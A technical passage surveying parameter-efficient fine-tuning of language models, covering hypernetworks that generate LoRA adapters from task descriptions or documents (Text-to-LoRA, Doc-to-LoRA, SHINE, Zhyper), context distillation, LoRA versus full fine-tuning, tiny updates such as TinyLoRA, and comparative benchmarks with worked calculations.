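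A LoRA update has so many values that most of the generator's parameters are in its output layer. Charakorn and colleagues therefore tried three designs, described in The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*. The largest has 55 million parameters and outputs A and B together. The 34-million-parameter version uses the same output layer for both matrices, and the 5-million-parameter version outputs one rank at a time. For comparison, a rank-8 LoRA on Mistral's query and value matrices has 3.4 million values. Separate adapters for all 479 training tasks would have 1.6 billion values, about 30 times the number of parameters in the largest generator.

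There are two ways to train the generator. In reconstruction training, researchers first train an ordinary LoRA for each task, and the generator learns to output the same matrices. Supervised training needs no existing adapters. It adds the generated adapter H(d) to the model's frozen weights θ, where H is the generator and d is the task description, and minimises the usual supervised loss of the resulting model, θ + H(d), on the task's examples. The gradient passes through the frozen model and the generated matrices but updates only H.

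Reconstruction worked well for known tasks. A generator trained on nine existing adapters produced copies that matched the originals on the corresponding tests. On new tasks it averaged 61.8 percent, while the supervised generator averaged 66.3. The explanation in The Decoder's report is that supervised training does better at grouping similar tasks. A further reason may be that many pairs of matrices give the same update. For any invertible r by r matrix M,

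(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

Two adapters can therefore behave identically and have completely different entries. Reconstruction penalises the generator for such differences, and supervised training does not.

Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025) later repeated the main experiment in *Zhyper*. The table gives average scores on ten reasoning, science, mathematics and programming benchmarks outside the training set. The original experiment's scores come from *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI.

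| Method | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.8 | not repeated |
| Description added to the prompt | 60.6 | not repeated |
| One LoRA trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7 | 66.4 |

Text-to-LoRA clearly beats putting the same description in the prompt. But most of its 11.9-point gain over the plain prompt comes from training on many tasks, since the single LoRA gains 10.5 points without ever receiving a description. Fitting the adapter to the new task adds only 1.4 points, and Abdalla and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Text-to-LoRA and the single LoRA.

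Scores fall when the description doesn't match the task, so the generator depends on its input. This can evidently happen even where a matching description adds little. Scores on new tasks also rose with the number of training tasks.

### Context distillation

Text-to-LoRA's descriptions name a kind of task and contain few facts. Moving the facts of a document into a model's weights needs a different training target, and the usual one is context distillation. The same model plays two parts. As the teacher, it answers a question x with the document c in its prompt. As the student, it answers without the document, and training changes the student's weights until its predictions match the teacher's. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

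KL(p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ_c))

Here θ_c denotes the student's weights. Suppose a document gives a museum's closing time as five. When asked for the closing time, the teacher gives "five" a probability of 0.9 and "six" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. The student learns to match the teacher's uncertainty as well as its preferred answer.

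Training on one question would teach the student little about the rest of the document, so in practice another model writes many questions about it. This makes the method slow. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing the questions and training on them takes over 100 seconds and more than 40 GB of memory for a short passage.

Doc-to-LoRA trains a hypernetwork, H, to do the same job in one step. The loss stays the same, but the student's weights are θ + H(c). Training adjusts H over millions of documents instead of a separate adapter for each. Charakorn and colleagues suggest using the method for instructions that would otherwise be included in every prompt, such as safety instructions.

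The training set has about 3.2 million texts, mostly educational web pages. Gemma 3 12B wrote ten questions for each web page. Gemma 2 2B, the model to be adapted, wrote the target answers with the text in its prompt. For each answer token, the dataset stores the scores of the 16 most likely tokens as the teacher's distribution.

### From a document to a LoRA

The frozen model first reads the document, which gives one activation vector per token at every layer. To make the LoRA for a layer, the generator takes the activations Z that enter that layer. It has r trained query vectors, where r is the rank, and these attend to the document's tokens:

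(u₁, …, u_r) = attention(Q, K(Z), V(Z))

This is called cross-attention because the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another. Each resulting vector uᵢ becomes one row of A and one column of B. The number of vectors depends only on r, so a text of 100 tokens and one of 8,000 tokens both give an adapter of rank 8. The actual generator has eight cross-attention blocks in sequence and adapts the last matrix of each feed-forward block.

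A longer document is cut into K chunks, and the generator makes an adapter for each one separately. Stacking the A matrices on top of each other and placing the B matrices side by side gives one adapter of rank rK. Its effect is the sum of the individual updates:

BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K

The adapter for a three-chunk document therefore has rank 24. The sum is the same in any order, so the adapter contains no information about the order of the chunks beyond clues in the text itself. If a fact depends on two chunks, the model can combine the information only when it answers a question.

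Training on several chunks from the beginning was unstable, so Charakorn and colleagues trained for 80,000 steps with one chunk per text and then for 20,000 steps with one to eight chunks.

### Finding a number in a long text

The first test hid a sentence with a four-digit number in a long distracting text. The model had to give the number without seeing the text. Training used texts of 32 to 256 tokens in up to eight chunks, while the test used chunks of up to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, or 40 chunks, and then fell gradually. With the text in its prompt, Gemma 2 2B failed soon after the length passed its context window of about 8,000 tokens.

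With a text of 128,000 tokens, the base model needed more than 12 GB of additional memory to answer, mostly for keys and values. With the generated adapter, it needed less than 50 MB. At that length, however, the base model could no longer find the number, and the adapter's accuracy had also dropped.

The task was much easier than storing a document. The question was the same in training and testing, so the generator only had to learn to pick out one number. This version also used a simpler generator, trained on the correct answers instead of a teacher's predictions. The result is good evidence that far more chunks can be joined than were joined in training, but we can learn little from it about how much of an ordinary text an adapter can hold.

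### Answering questions about real documents

On SQuAD, the full version of Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5 percent of the score that the same model gets with the passage in its prompt. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer. Doc-to-LoRA reached 65.5 percent on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, and 90.6 percent on ROPES, which requires applying background information. Context distillation with 20 generated questions reached 68.9, 50.4 and 77.6 percent on SQuAD, DROP and ROPES, respectively. Raising the generated adapter's rank from 8 to 16 improved Doc-to-LoRA's results to 89.6 percent on SQuAD and 71.1 percent on DROP.

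Doc-to-LoRA's training data had included other passages from SQuAD, ROPES and DROP. When trained without them, it did slightly better on SQuAD and ROPES but fell to 57.4 percent on DROP. Familiarity with the question format therefore can't explain its success on SQuAD and ROPES.

Doc-to-LoRA's lead over ordinary distillation depends on how long distillation is allowed to run. On 100 SQuAD passages, distillation reached 50.6 percent with 20 questions per passage and 65.0 percent with 100, which took over ten minutes per passage. Doc-to-LoRA reached 86.6 percent in a tenth of a second. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation would overtake it with hundreds or thousands of questions.

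Results were less consistent for long documents, which ran to 32,000 tokens, while the longest training text had 2,344. The table again shows each score as a percentage of the score with the document in the prompt, where the document was cut to fit the context window. The last column shows results from training directly on the test question, which gives an upper limit but would not be possible in real use.

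| Dataset | Distillation, 25 generated questions | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation on the test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 74.5 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| QASPER | 48.0 | 53.4 | 94.5 |
| MultiFieldQA | 52.8 | 48.1 | 104.1 |

The last column shows that a rank-8 adapter can store the answer to a single question. On QASPER, which uses research papers, and on MultiFieldQA, the generated adapter gives about half the benefit of putting the document in the prompt. Scores with the document in the prompt were low, between 0.34 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

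The generator can also take activations from a different model than the one it adapts. Charakorn and colleagues used only text to train a generator that turns activations from Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images, into adapters for Gemma 2 2B, which doesn't. When Gemma 3 was given a photograph, the adapted Gemma 2 picked the right one of ten classes 75 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. Its score on SQuAD fell from 81.4 to 70.5 percent of the in-prompt score.

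### Where the cost goes

Doc-to-LoRA's generator has 309 million trainable parameters, for a base model of roughly 2 billion. One generated rank-8 adapter for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B has 8 × (9,216 + 2,304) × 26 = 2.4 million values. The generator is therefore about 129 times as large as one of its adapters, so the method trains few parameters per document only if the generator is used for many documents. *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA*, by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed both methods, presents this as the purpose: the generator is trained once, and each later adapter then takes almost no computation to produce.

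Training the generator took about five days on eight H200 graphics processors, or 960 processor-hours. Distilling one SQuAD passage with 20 questions took 129 seconds on one H200. At these rates, the generator saves computing time only after about 27,000 passages, not counting the work of writing its training questions. Compared with distillation using 100 questions, it saves time after about 5,500 passages. Moving to a new base model requires training a new generator.

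The hypernetwork uses less memory but takes longer when it generates the adapters one layer at a time. For the long documents of 2WikiMultihopQA, this took 0.6 seconds and 3.8 GB, compared with 0.2 seconds and 11.5 GB for generating all the layers' adapters at once.

### Larger and smaller generators

Both Sakana generators limit the information used to make an adapter. Text-to-LoRA compresses the whole description into one vector. Doc-to-LoRA makes each layer's adapter from the activations entering that layer, so information from later layers can't influence it. In ordinary training, by contrast, the gradient for an early layer depends on all the layers after it.

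In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a generator without these restrictions. It appends a row of trained memory vectors to the document and processes both with the frozen model plus an extra LoRA for this purpose. A small transformer then takes the memory vectors' activations from every layer of the model. Its own layers alternate between attention across the model's depth and attention across the memory positions, so deep layers can affect the adapters of shallow ones. The generator splits and reshapes the final activations into the LoRA matrices, so it needs no large output layer.

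The adapter's size determines the number of memory vectors. For a model shaped like Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-8 LoRA on all seven large matrices of a layer has 655,360 values. Each memory vector supplies 4,096 of them, so SHINE would need 160 vectors. Liu and colleagues pretrained the generator on 6 billion tokens, then trained it on questions and answers. They found that it clearly outperformed earlier methods and kept improving with more training.

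Zhyper goes the opposite way and generates almost nothing. Abdalla and colleagues train one pair of LoRA matrices for each adapted weight matrix and use it for every task. The generator outputs only a short vector z, which rescales the r numbers between them:

W′ = W + B diag(z) A

To adapt Mistral's query and value matrices at rank 8, Zhyper generates 512 numbers instead of 3.4 million. It has 4.2 million trained parameters in total, compared with 110 million for the version of Text-to-LoRA it was tested against. Zhyper averaged 65.9 percent on the ten benchmarks, and Text-to-LoRA averaged 66.4 percent. In Zhyper, all tasks must share the same eight directions in each matrix and can differ only in the strengths of those directions.

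### Cultures, skills and feedback

One LoRA for all tasks did nearly as well on those benchmarks as either generator, so the benchmarks are a poor test of what a description adds. Abdalla and colleagues found a bigger difference with descriptions of cultures. They trained Zhyper on questions and popular answers from Reddit forums about particular countries, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about everyday customs. For countries outside the training set, Zhyper scored 67.8 percent, one LoRA for all cultures 64.9, Text-to-LoRA 63.6 and a description in the prompt 62.9. In a harder true-or-false version, Zhyper scored 36.3 percent, the single LoRA 29.1, Text-to-LoRA 32.1 and the description in the prompt 31.5.

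Another version of Zhyper received only a code for the country, much like HyperFormer's task vectors. On countries from the training set, it scored 70.3 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for the version with text descriptions. Using descriptions therefore barely reduced accuracy, and it allowed the generator to handle new countries. The training answers reflect the opinions of Reddit users, who may differ from a country's general population.

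Other generators take as input instructions for AI agents, which are models that act over many steps. *Parametric Skills* (2026) starts from SHINE's pretraining and turns a skill's written description into a LoRA. The first of its three training stages teaches the generator to make adapters that let the model reproduce the skill's text.

In *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the generator's input changes while the agent works. The agent tries a task, such as putting a clean tomato in a microwave in a simulated house. If it fails, a supervisor, which can be the same model or a stronger one, writes down what went wrong and a general skill that would help. The generator turns the standard instructions, some examples and the supervisor's latest comments into a LoRA that replaces the previous one, and the agent tries again. The agent's own prompt contains only the task and what has happened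 in the current attempt.

Wen and colleagues collected the training data by running agents with the comments in their prompts and keeping the successful attempts. The generator then received the comments, and the adapted agent learned to repeat the successful actions without the comments in its prompt. Training applied the supervised loss to each action. Either Doc-to-LoRA or SHINE can serve as the generator.

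With Qwen3-4B, vSFT's success rate on the household tasks of ALFWorld was 13.9 percent higher than that of Reflexion, which puts the comments in the prompt. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it was 18.2 percent higher. vSFT also beat GRPO by 8.7 percent on ALFWorld and 4.8 percent on WebShop, using only 4 and 10 percent as many training attempts. Reflexion is the closer comparison because it also retries a task after written feedback. GRPO learns in advance, while vSFT gets comments on the test task itself.

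Wen and colleagues also took tasks that the agent had failed at first and gave it identical comments through a prompt and through an adapter. The adapter guided the agent more effectively. Merging adapters from separate tasks gave a lasting improvement that carried over to new tasks.

Hyperdecoders, an earlier method, generates a separate adapter for each input. It averaged 67.3 percent on the ten benchmarks in Abdalla's comparison, above both Text-to-LoRA and Zhyper. *MoEGen* (2026) also adapts to each input, by choosing among short trained codes that determine which LoRA a shared generator makes. Both methods require running the generator for every request.

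### When generated adapters fail

Generators do worse on tasks unlike those in their training set. The Decoder reports this for Text-to-LoRA, which also does worse when the task description is vague. The drop in performance varies greatly between tasks. In Abdalla's replication, adapters trained on each task's own examples scored about 4 points higher on average than Text-to-LoRA's across eight benchmarks. Nearly three quarters of that gap came from HellaSwag, where the trained adapter scored 87.9 percent and the generated one 64.9 percent. The generated adapter scored higher on two of the eight benchmarks.

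Distance from the training set is hard to measure in advance, and a small test can make it look like the cause of a weak result when it isn't. Abdalla and colleagues found that Zhyper did worse than a single LoRA for all cultures on questions about Oceania, and they suspect that the region differs too much from those in training. But the scores for Oceania differ by multiples of about 3.8 points, which implies roughly 26 questions, so the 7.7-point gap is a difference of two answers.

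Some failures depend on the base model. With Mistral-7B, Doc-to-LoRA worked on short passages, but on long documents neither it nor ordinary distillation did much better than the model with no document. Charakorn and colleagues don't explain why.

A model can also score higher while leaving out more of the correct answer. On SQuAD, Mistral had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.63 with an adapter from Generative Adapter, a related method, and 0.52 with one from Doc-to-LoRA. But its answers contained 64 percent of the correct words with Generative Adapter and 84 percent with Doc-to-LoRA. Generative Adapter had the higher F1 because its answers were shorter, and F1 penalises extra words.

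A more serious problem is that a generated adapter can interfere with what the model already knows. Charakorn and colleagues tested this by giving Doc-to-LoRA texts unrelated to the question. When answering SQuAD questions from its own knowledge, the base model scored 0.201 with the sentence "You are a useful assistant" in its prompt, but 0.096 with an adapter generated from that sentence. In the same comparison with an unrelated book chapter, the score fell from 0.175 to 0.126. Ordinary distillation of the same texts caused no loss, so the damage comes from the generator and not from LoRA itself.

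The likely reason is that every question in the generator's training was about its input text. It wasn't trained to make adapters that leave answers to unrelated questions unchanged, so the adapted model may treat any question as if it were about the document. Charakorn and colleagues propose adding unrelated questions to the training data but haven't tested this.

When a document contradicts something the model learned in pretraining, the adapter has to override the old answer. A generator with a strong tendency to preserve existing knowledge could fail to do this. Liu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Cheng and others that traces failures of generated adapters to conflicts of this general kind between the adapter and the base model. Doc-to-LoRA's tests with unrelated texts don't cover this case, and most of its question-answering tests don't separate facts that are new to the model from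 facts that contradict what it already learned.

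## Choosing a method and the number of parameters

Published parameter counts are hard to compare because they refer to different models, so the table below compares five methods on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. This model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries. Its keys and values have 1,024 entries each, and its feed-forward blocks widen the vector to 14,336 entries.

Rank-1 LoRA trains one value for each input and each output of a matrix. That is 8,192 values each for the query matrix and the output projection, 5,120 each for the key and value matrices, and 18,432 for each of the three feed-forward matrices. The total is 81,920 per layer.

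| Method | Trained values | Context used | Extra computation per token | Mixed-task batches | Folds into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 20 tokens | 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 | 20 positions | attention to 20 more positions | yes | no |
| One additive vector per layer | 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 | none | 131,072 additions | yes | yes, as new biases |
| (IA)³ | 32 × (1,024 + 1,024 + 14,336) = 524,288 | none | 524,288 multiplications | yes | yes |
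| Prefix, 20 positions | 20 × 32 × 2,048 = 1,310,720 | 20 positions | attention to 20 more positions | yes | no |
| Rank-1 LoRA, all matrices | 32 × 81,920 = 2,621,440 | none | about 2.6 million multiplications | yes, with suitable software | yes |

Thinking Machines Lab counts about 3 million values for the same LoRA, probably because its count includes the 132,352 values that LoRA adds for the matrix that produces the token scores.

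Rank-1 LoRA adds only about 0.03 percent to the model's arithmetic. An operator can't have the benefits of the last two columns at once, because a folded model serves only one task. A soft prompt is the smallest file in the table, at 164 KB in 16-bit numbers, but if an operator computes its keys and values once and keeps them in memory, they take up 2.6 MB, as much as the prefix.

### How much each trained value can hold

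Tan and colleagues measured the capacity of adapters in bits. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, none of which a model could predict without training on the sequence. If the adapted model gives a sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, encoding the sequence with that model takes 100 bits, so the adapter has stored the other 604.

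On a model with 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained value, rank-16 LoRA stored 3.40 and rank-1 LoRA stored 2.39. An adapter with about 37,000 trained values stored 3.06 bits per value on the feed-forward matrices, but one of about the same size on the attention matrices stored 2.03. A soft prompt of about that size stored only 0.19 bits per value.

Rank-1 LoRA on two larger Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per value. At that rate, the LoRA in the table could hold 5.2 to 6.6 million bits. The soft prompt would hold about 16,000 bits if the result of a single run on a tiny model carries over. The soft prompt has 1/32 as many values as the LoRA but, by these estimates, less than 1/300 of its capacity.

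### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate in every case. In the main supervised tests, the models trained for one pass over a large instruction-following dataset and part of a dataset of worked reasoning. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly identical learning curves. Lower ranks followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, with the smallest ranks falling behind earliest. They kept improving, but more slowly, so slow learning can be a sign that an adapter is too small for its data.

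On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank didn't help. The likely reason is that the product BA is harder to optimise than the matrix W itself. Both methods did best with small batches, so this mainly affects people who use large ones to speed up training.

The third weakness was applying LoRA only to the attention matrices, as the original LoRA work recommended. Rank 256 on the attention matrices performed worse than rank 128 on the feed-forward matrices, although both train about 0.25 billion parameters. Applying LoRA to both sets of matrices was no better than applying it to the feed-forward matrices alone.

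In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The first tests used Llama 3.1 8B, because Qwen's pretraining data includes material that improves its performance on mathematics. A larger test with Qwen3 8B gave the same result, including on competition problems outside the training set. Hugging Face's guide to these experiments reports a repeat with SmolLM3 3B, in which the reward curve of rank-1 LoRA followed that of full fine-tuning over 500 steps.

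Some evidence also comes from outside mathematics. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when Llama 7B was trained on human preferences.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit to 14 models gave a factor of 9.8. The factor seems to be nearer 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, because B starts at zero and changes to A have almost no effect until B grows. Thinking Machines Lab has no theory for the factor of ten, but it can explain why the best rate hardly depends on rank. The product (1/r)BA is an average of r rank-1 updates, which all have the same expected value after the first step, so a rate that works at rank 8 should be close to right at rank 64.

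A poor learning rate can make LoRA look weaker than it is. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), models trained to classify unsafe prompts scored 84.6 percent with full fine-tuning and 82.6 percent with LoRA, with 15 runs each and learning rates fixed in advance. A later search found that each method did best at a quarter of its planned rate. On validation data, using the planned rates instead of the best ones lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, a difference that could account for the whole gap. Both the planned and the best rates for LoRA were ten times those for full fine-tuning.

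The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes LoRA as more sensitive to its settings than full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, however, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

*SRPO* (2026), which trains models on reflections about their failed attempts, also provides some support for near-equality between LoRA and full fine-tuning, though with reservations. Rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8 percent of full fine-tuning's score on the 2024 AIME with about a third of the memory. Full fine-tuning scored 73.3 percent on the 30 problems, so the difference is about half a problem.

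*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained a small Qwen model in stages to look progressively further ahead. At ranks 8 and 64, the model reached the same final stage as with full fine-tuning and used slightly less computation. But rank 8 needed 56 percent more training steps and rank 64 13 percent more, in one run each.

### How much information a reward carries

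Thinking Machines Lab attributes the success of rank-1 LoRA to how little it has to store. Each answer in the lab's mathematics example carries at most one bit, so the 320,000 answers carry at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA can hold at least 16 times as much, according to measurements by Tan and colleagues. Text carries about one bit per token, so just 320 reference solutions of 1,000 tokens each would contain about 320,000 bits.

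The limit of one bit follows from the form of the policy-gradient update. For one answer y to a problem x, the update is

G = ∇ log p(y | x) · Adv

where Adv, the advantage, is the reward minus the average reward for that problem. The first factor depends only on the model and the answer it happened to sample. Everything the update reveals about which answers earn rewards therefore comes through Adv, and no calculation can add information that its inputs lack.

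One bit is the most a right-or-wrong reward can carry, when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the reward carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 this is 0.47 bits, which reduces the total in the example to about 150,000. At p = 0 it is zero, so a model that never finds a right answer learns nothing from this kind of reward, whatever the size of its adapter.

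The argument shows that rank 1 has enough capacity, but not that training will find a good solution. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, rank-1 LoRA left a reasoning model's average score unchanged at 40.5 percent, while rank 16 raised it to 43.9 percent. Lack of capacity is very unlikely to be the cause, but the learning rate may have contributed. Yin and colleagues used the same rate for all ranks, whereas Thinking Machines Lab tuned it separately for each rank and found that the best rate was somewhat lower at rank 1. The model used by Yin and colleagues had also learned to reason from a stronger model beforehand, which may have left less room for a small update to improve it.

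### Thirteen trained numbers

Rank 1 is the smallest ordinary LoRA. Morris and colleagues went further down with TinyLoRA. It splits each frozen matrix W into directions and strengths, a standard operation called singular value decomposition, and keeps only the r strongest: W ≈ UΣVᵀ. Training then changes how these directions combine:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

The r-by-r matrices P₁ to P_u are random and fixed, and only the numbers v₁ to v_u are trained. Ranks above 2 made the results worse.

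Different matrices can share the same trainable numbers. If every matrix in the model shares a single number v₁, changing it moves billions of weights along one fixed path. Qwen2.5 7B has 196 large matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers. Dividing them into groups of up to 16, with one number per group, would give the 13 numbers of the best-known experiment, which take up 26 bytes in 16-bit format.

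Training 120 parameters instead of 13 raised the GSM8K score from 91 to 95 percent with reinforcement learning, but only from 83 to 84 percent with supervised training. Supervised training worked best when it updated at least a million parameters.

The gain from training 13 parameters is 15 points or 3.6 points, depending on whether the untrained model's baseline is 76 percent, as in this set-up, or 88.2 percent, as in another. The lower baseline may be a mix-up, because 76.0 percent is the untrained 3-billion-parameter model's score in the other set-up, but a different prompt or answer format could also explain it.

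GSM8K is also too easy to separate the sizes: where the model started at 88.2, 13 numbers did as well as full fine-tuning. An average over six mathematics benchmarks, five of them harder, is more informative:

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 numbers | 196 or 252 numbers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |
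| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 37.2 | not reported | 43.7 | 59.5 |

Training 13 parameters gives the 7B Instruct model two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gives it 87 percent. The Math model gets only 29 percent of its gain from full fine-tuning with 196 parameters, but 70 percent with 392. These shares are approximate because the first and last columns come from other work.

Llama models improved less than Qwen. They barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85 percent on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues point out that Qwen may have been pretrained on similar problems, which would make its results a poor guide to other models.

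Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended TinyLoRA to programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, where TinyLoRA kept 84 to 97 percent of ordinary LoRA's performance. However, they first trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA and reinforcement learning, then trained the TinyLoRA student to imitate it on the student's own answers. In mathematics, this gave 10 percent higher rewards than training TinyLoRA directly. The performance of a tiny update can therefore depend on first training many more parameters.

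Their purpose was to guarantee how well a model will do on new problems. With m training problems, n sampled answers to each, and an update that compresses to C bits, the true accuracy is, with probability 1 − δ, no lower than the training accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√n) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

For an update of 26 bytes (C = 208), 7,500 problems, δ = 0.05 and many samples per problem, the formula gives 10 percentage points. For rank-1 LoRA in 16-bit numbers, C is about 42 million and the formula gives no guarantee. Such a guarantee is one of the few reasons to train 13 parameters rather than a few million, since either update fits easily on any computer that can run the model.

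### Whether so small an update can teach anything

The small size of the update strongly supports the idea that the model already had the knowledge needed for GSM8K. Its 208 bits are enough to store seven random eight-digit numbers, but certainly not the methods of school mathematics. The matrices P are random and the directions come from the frozen weights, so no other part of TinyLoRA could have supplied that knowledge.

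Success after training a few parameters is evidence that the model already had a skill only if those parameters hold too few bits to encode the skill themselves, and not all "parameter-efficient" methods meet this condition. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-1 LoRA on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to memorise 98 percent of the information in 800 random sequences, about 550,000 bits that the model could not have known. LoRA could store just as much on a frozen model with random weights, once training could also adjust the scale of its output. Success with rank-1 LoRA therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the skill.

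The phrase "already has" is also ambiguous. Suppose a model can decode messages in which every letter is shifted by some number of places. Fewer than five bits are enough to specify which of the 25 shifts to use. The model might then perform a task it had never performed before, using only skills it already had. A small update can select and combine existing skills, and its size alone doesn't show how new the combination is.

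Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure the information that training actually adds. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L the final model's average loss on test data. Then

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

If the first answer takes 3 bits to encode, the second takes 2 and each later one takes 1, and the final test loss is 1 bit per answer, the excess description length (EDL) is (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 3 bits. A large improvement with a small EDL suggests that training mostly brought out an existing ability. Learning the required answer format can also produce a quick early gain, which has to be distinguished from a gain in the ability itself.

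*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and finds that bringing out an ability the model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to the same level. Controlled experiments that varied the model's prior knowledge support a causal link between that knowledge and the amount of information needed. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent.

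The reverse inference, that a model lacks an ability because a small update failed, is much weaker. Training a handful of parameters barely improved Llama, but training 500 worked well. Donoway and colleagues note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. Model size also matters. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions recovered substantial reasoning ability in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse. It is still unknown whether the smaller models lacked the ability or only needed more training to show it.

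### Benchmarks that compare several methods

Belanec and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison on language tasks, which covers 27 datasets. Without further training, Llama 3 8B Instruct averages 56.6 across them.

| Method | Trained values | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 14.7 million | 80.1 |
| Layer-normalisation gains | 0.27 million | 77.8 |
| Biases | 0.16 million | 75.3 |
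| (IA)³ | 0.20 million | 74.7 |
| P-tuning | 53.1 million | 51.7 |
| Soft prompt, 100 tokens | 0.41 million | 50.0 |
| Prefix, 32 positions | 34.2 million | 45.9 |

On average, the last three methods left the model worse than before. P-tuning is a soft prompt that a small network generates during training, and most of its 53 million values belong to that network. On some tasks the three methods scored zero, usually because the model gave the same label every time. All seven methods used the same learning rate, which was 6,000 times lower than in Lester's successful soft-prompt experiments, so the table is better evidence that soft prompts fail without a tuned learning rate than that they fail in general.

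In the benchmark, parameter count was also a poor guide to memory use. The penalties that Belanec and colleagues report imply that soft-prompt training peaked at about 42 GB and LoRA at about 28 GB, even though LoRA trained 36 times as many parameters. A soft prompt adds positions that take up memory in every layer, while the trained parameters themselves take up almost none.

Belanec and colleagues combine accuracy and resource use in one score. They multiply average accuracy by a penalty of 1/(1 + amount used/reference amount) for each of parameters, computation and memory. Training only the layer-normalisation gains scores 60.19, training only the biases 60.10 and LoRA 60.08. These methods are effectively tied, and a smaller penalty for parameters puts LoRA first.

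For reinforcement learning, Yin and colleagues tested over a dozen methods and advised readers to stop using plain LoRA. DoRA averaged 46.6 percent, ahead of full fine-tuning at 44.9 and LoRA at 42.5. It is a variant of LoRA that trains the length of each weight column separately from its direction. PiSSA, which starts LoRA's matrices from the strongest directions of W, collapsed to 0.2 percent.

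DoRA's advantage over LoRA nearly disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model, where DoRA scored 55.0 and LoRA 54.8. LoRA and full fine-tuning were also trained at the same learning rate, which can't suit both if their best rates differ by a factor of ten. Rank 16 beat rank 32 by 1.4 points, so differences of that size may be noise. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that LoRA variants reach similar scores in mathematics when each is trained at its own best learning rate. Users therefore have little reason to replace plain LoRA with a variant before tuning LoRA's learning rate.

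*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) tested several families of methods on models that predict brain activity. (IA)³ achieved 62 percent of LoRA's gain with 0.64 percent of its parameters. With LoRA's learning rate, (IA)³ would have scored near the bottom of its own range. A bottleneck adapter the same size as LoRA achieved about 80 percent of LoRA's gain.

### A procedure for choosing

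The choice of method depends first on access to the model. Someone who can only send and receive text is limited to written prompts or whatever fine-tuning the provider sells. Contrastive vectors need access to activations but no training. Every trained method needs gradients through the frozen model, which in practice means having the weights or using a service that does the training. Whatever the level of access, a good written prompt is the baseline for comparison, because it takes almost no effort to try.

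The choice of method also depends on what data is available for training. With a description or a document but no examples, a generated adapter is possible if someone has already trained a generator for that model. With a few dozen labelled examples, (IA)³ with its fixed recipe is a sensible start for classification, and low-rank LoRA is the safer choice for generating text. With an automatic reward, LoRA of rank 1 to 32 is usually enough if the model sometimes succeeds before this training. If it never does, it needs supervised examples first.

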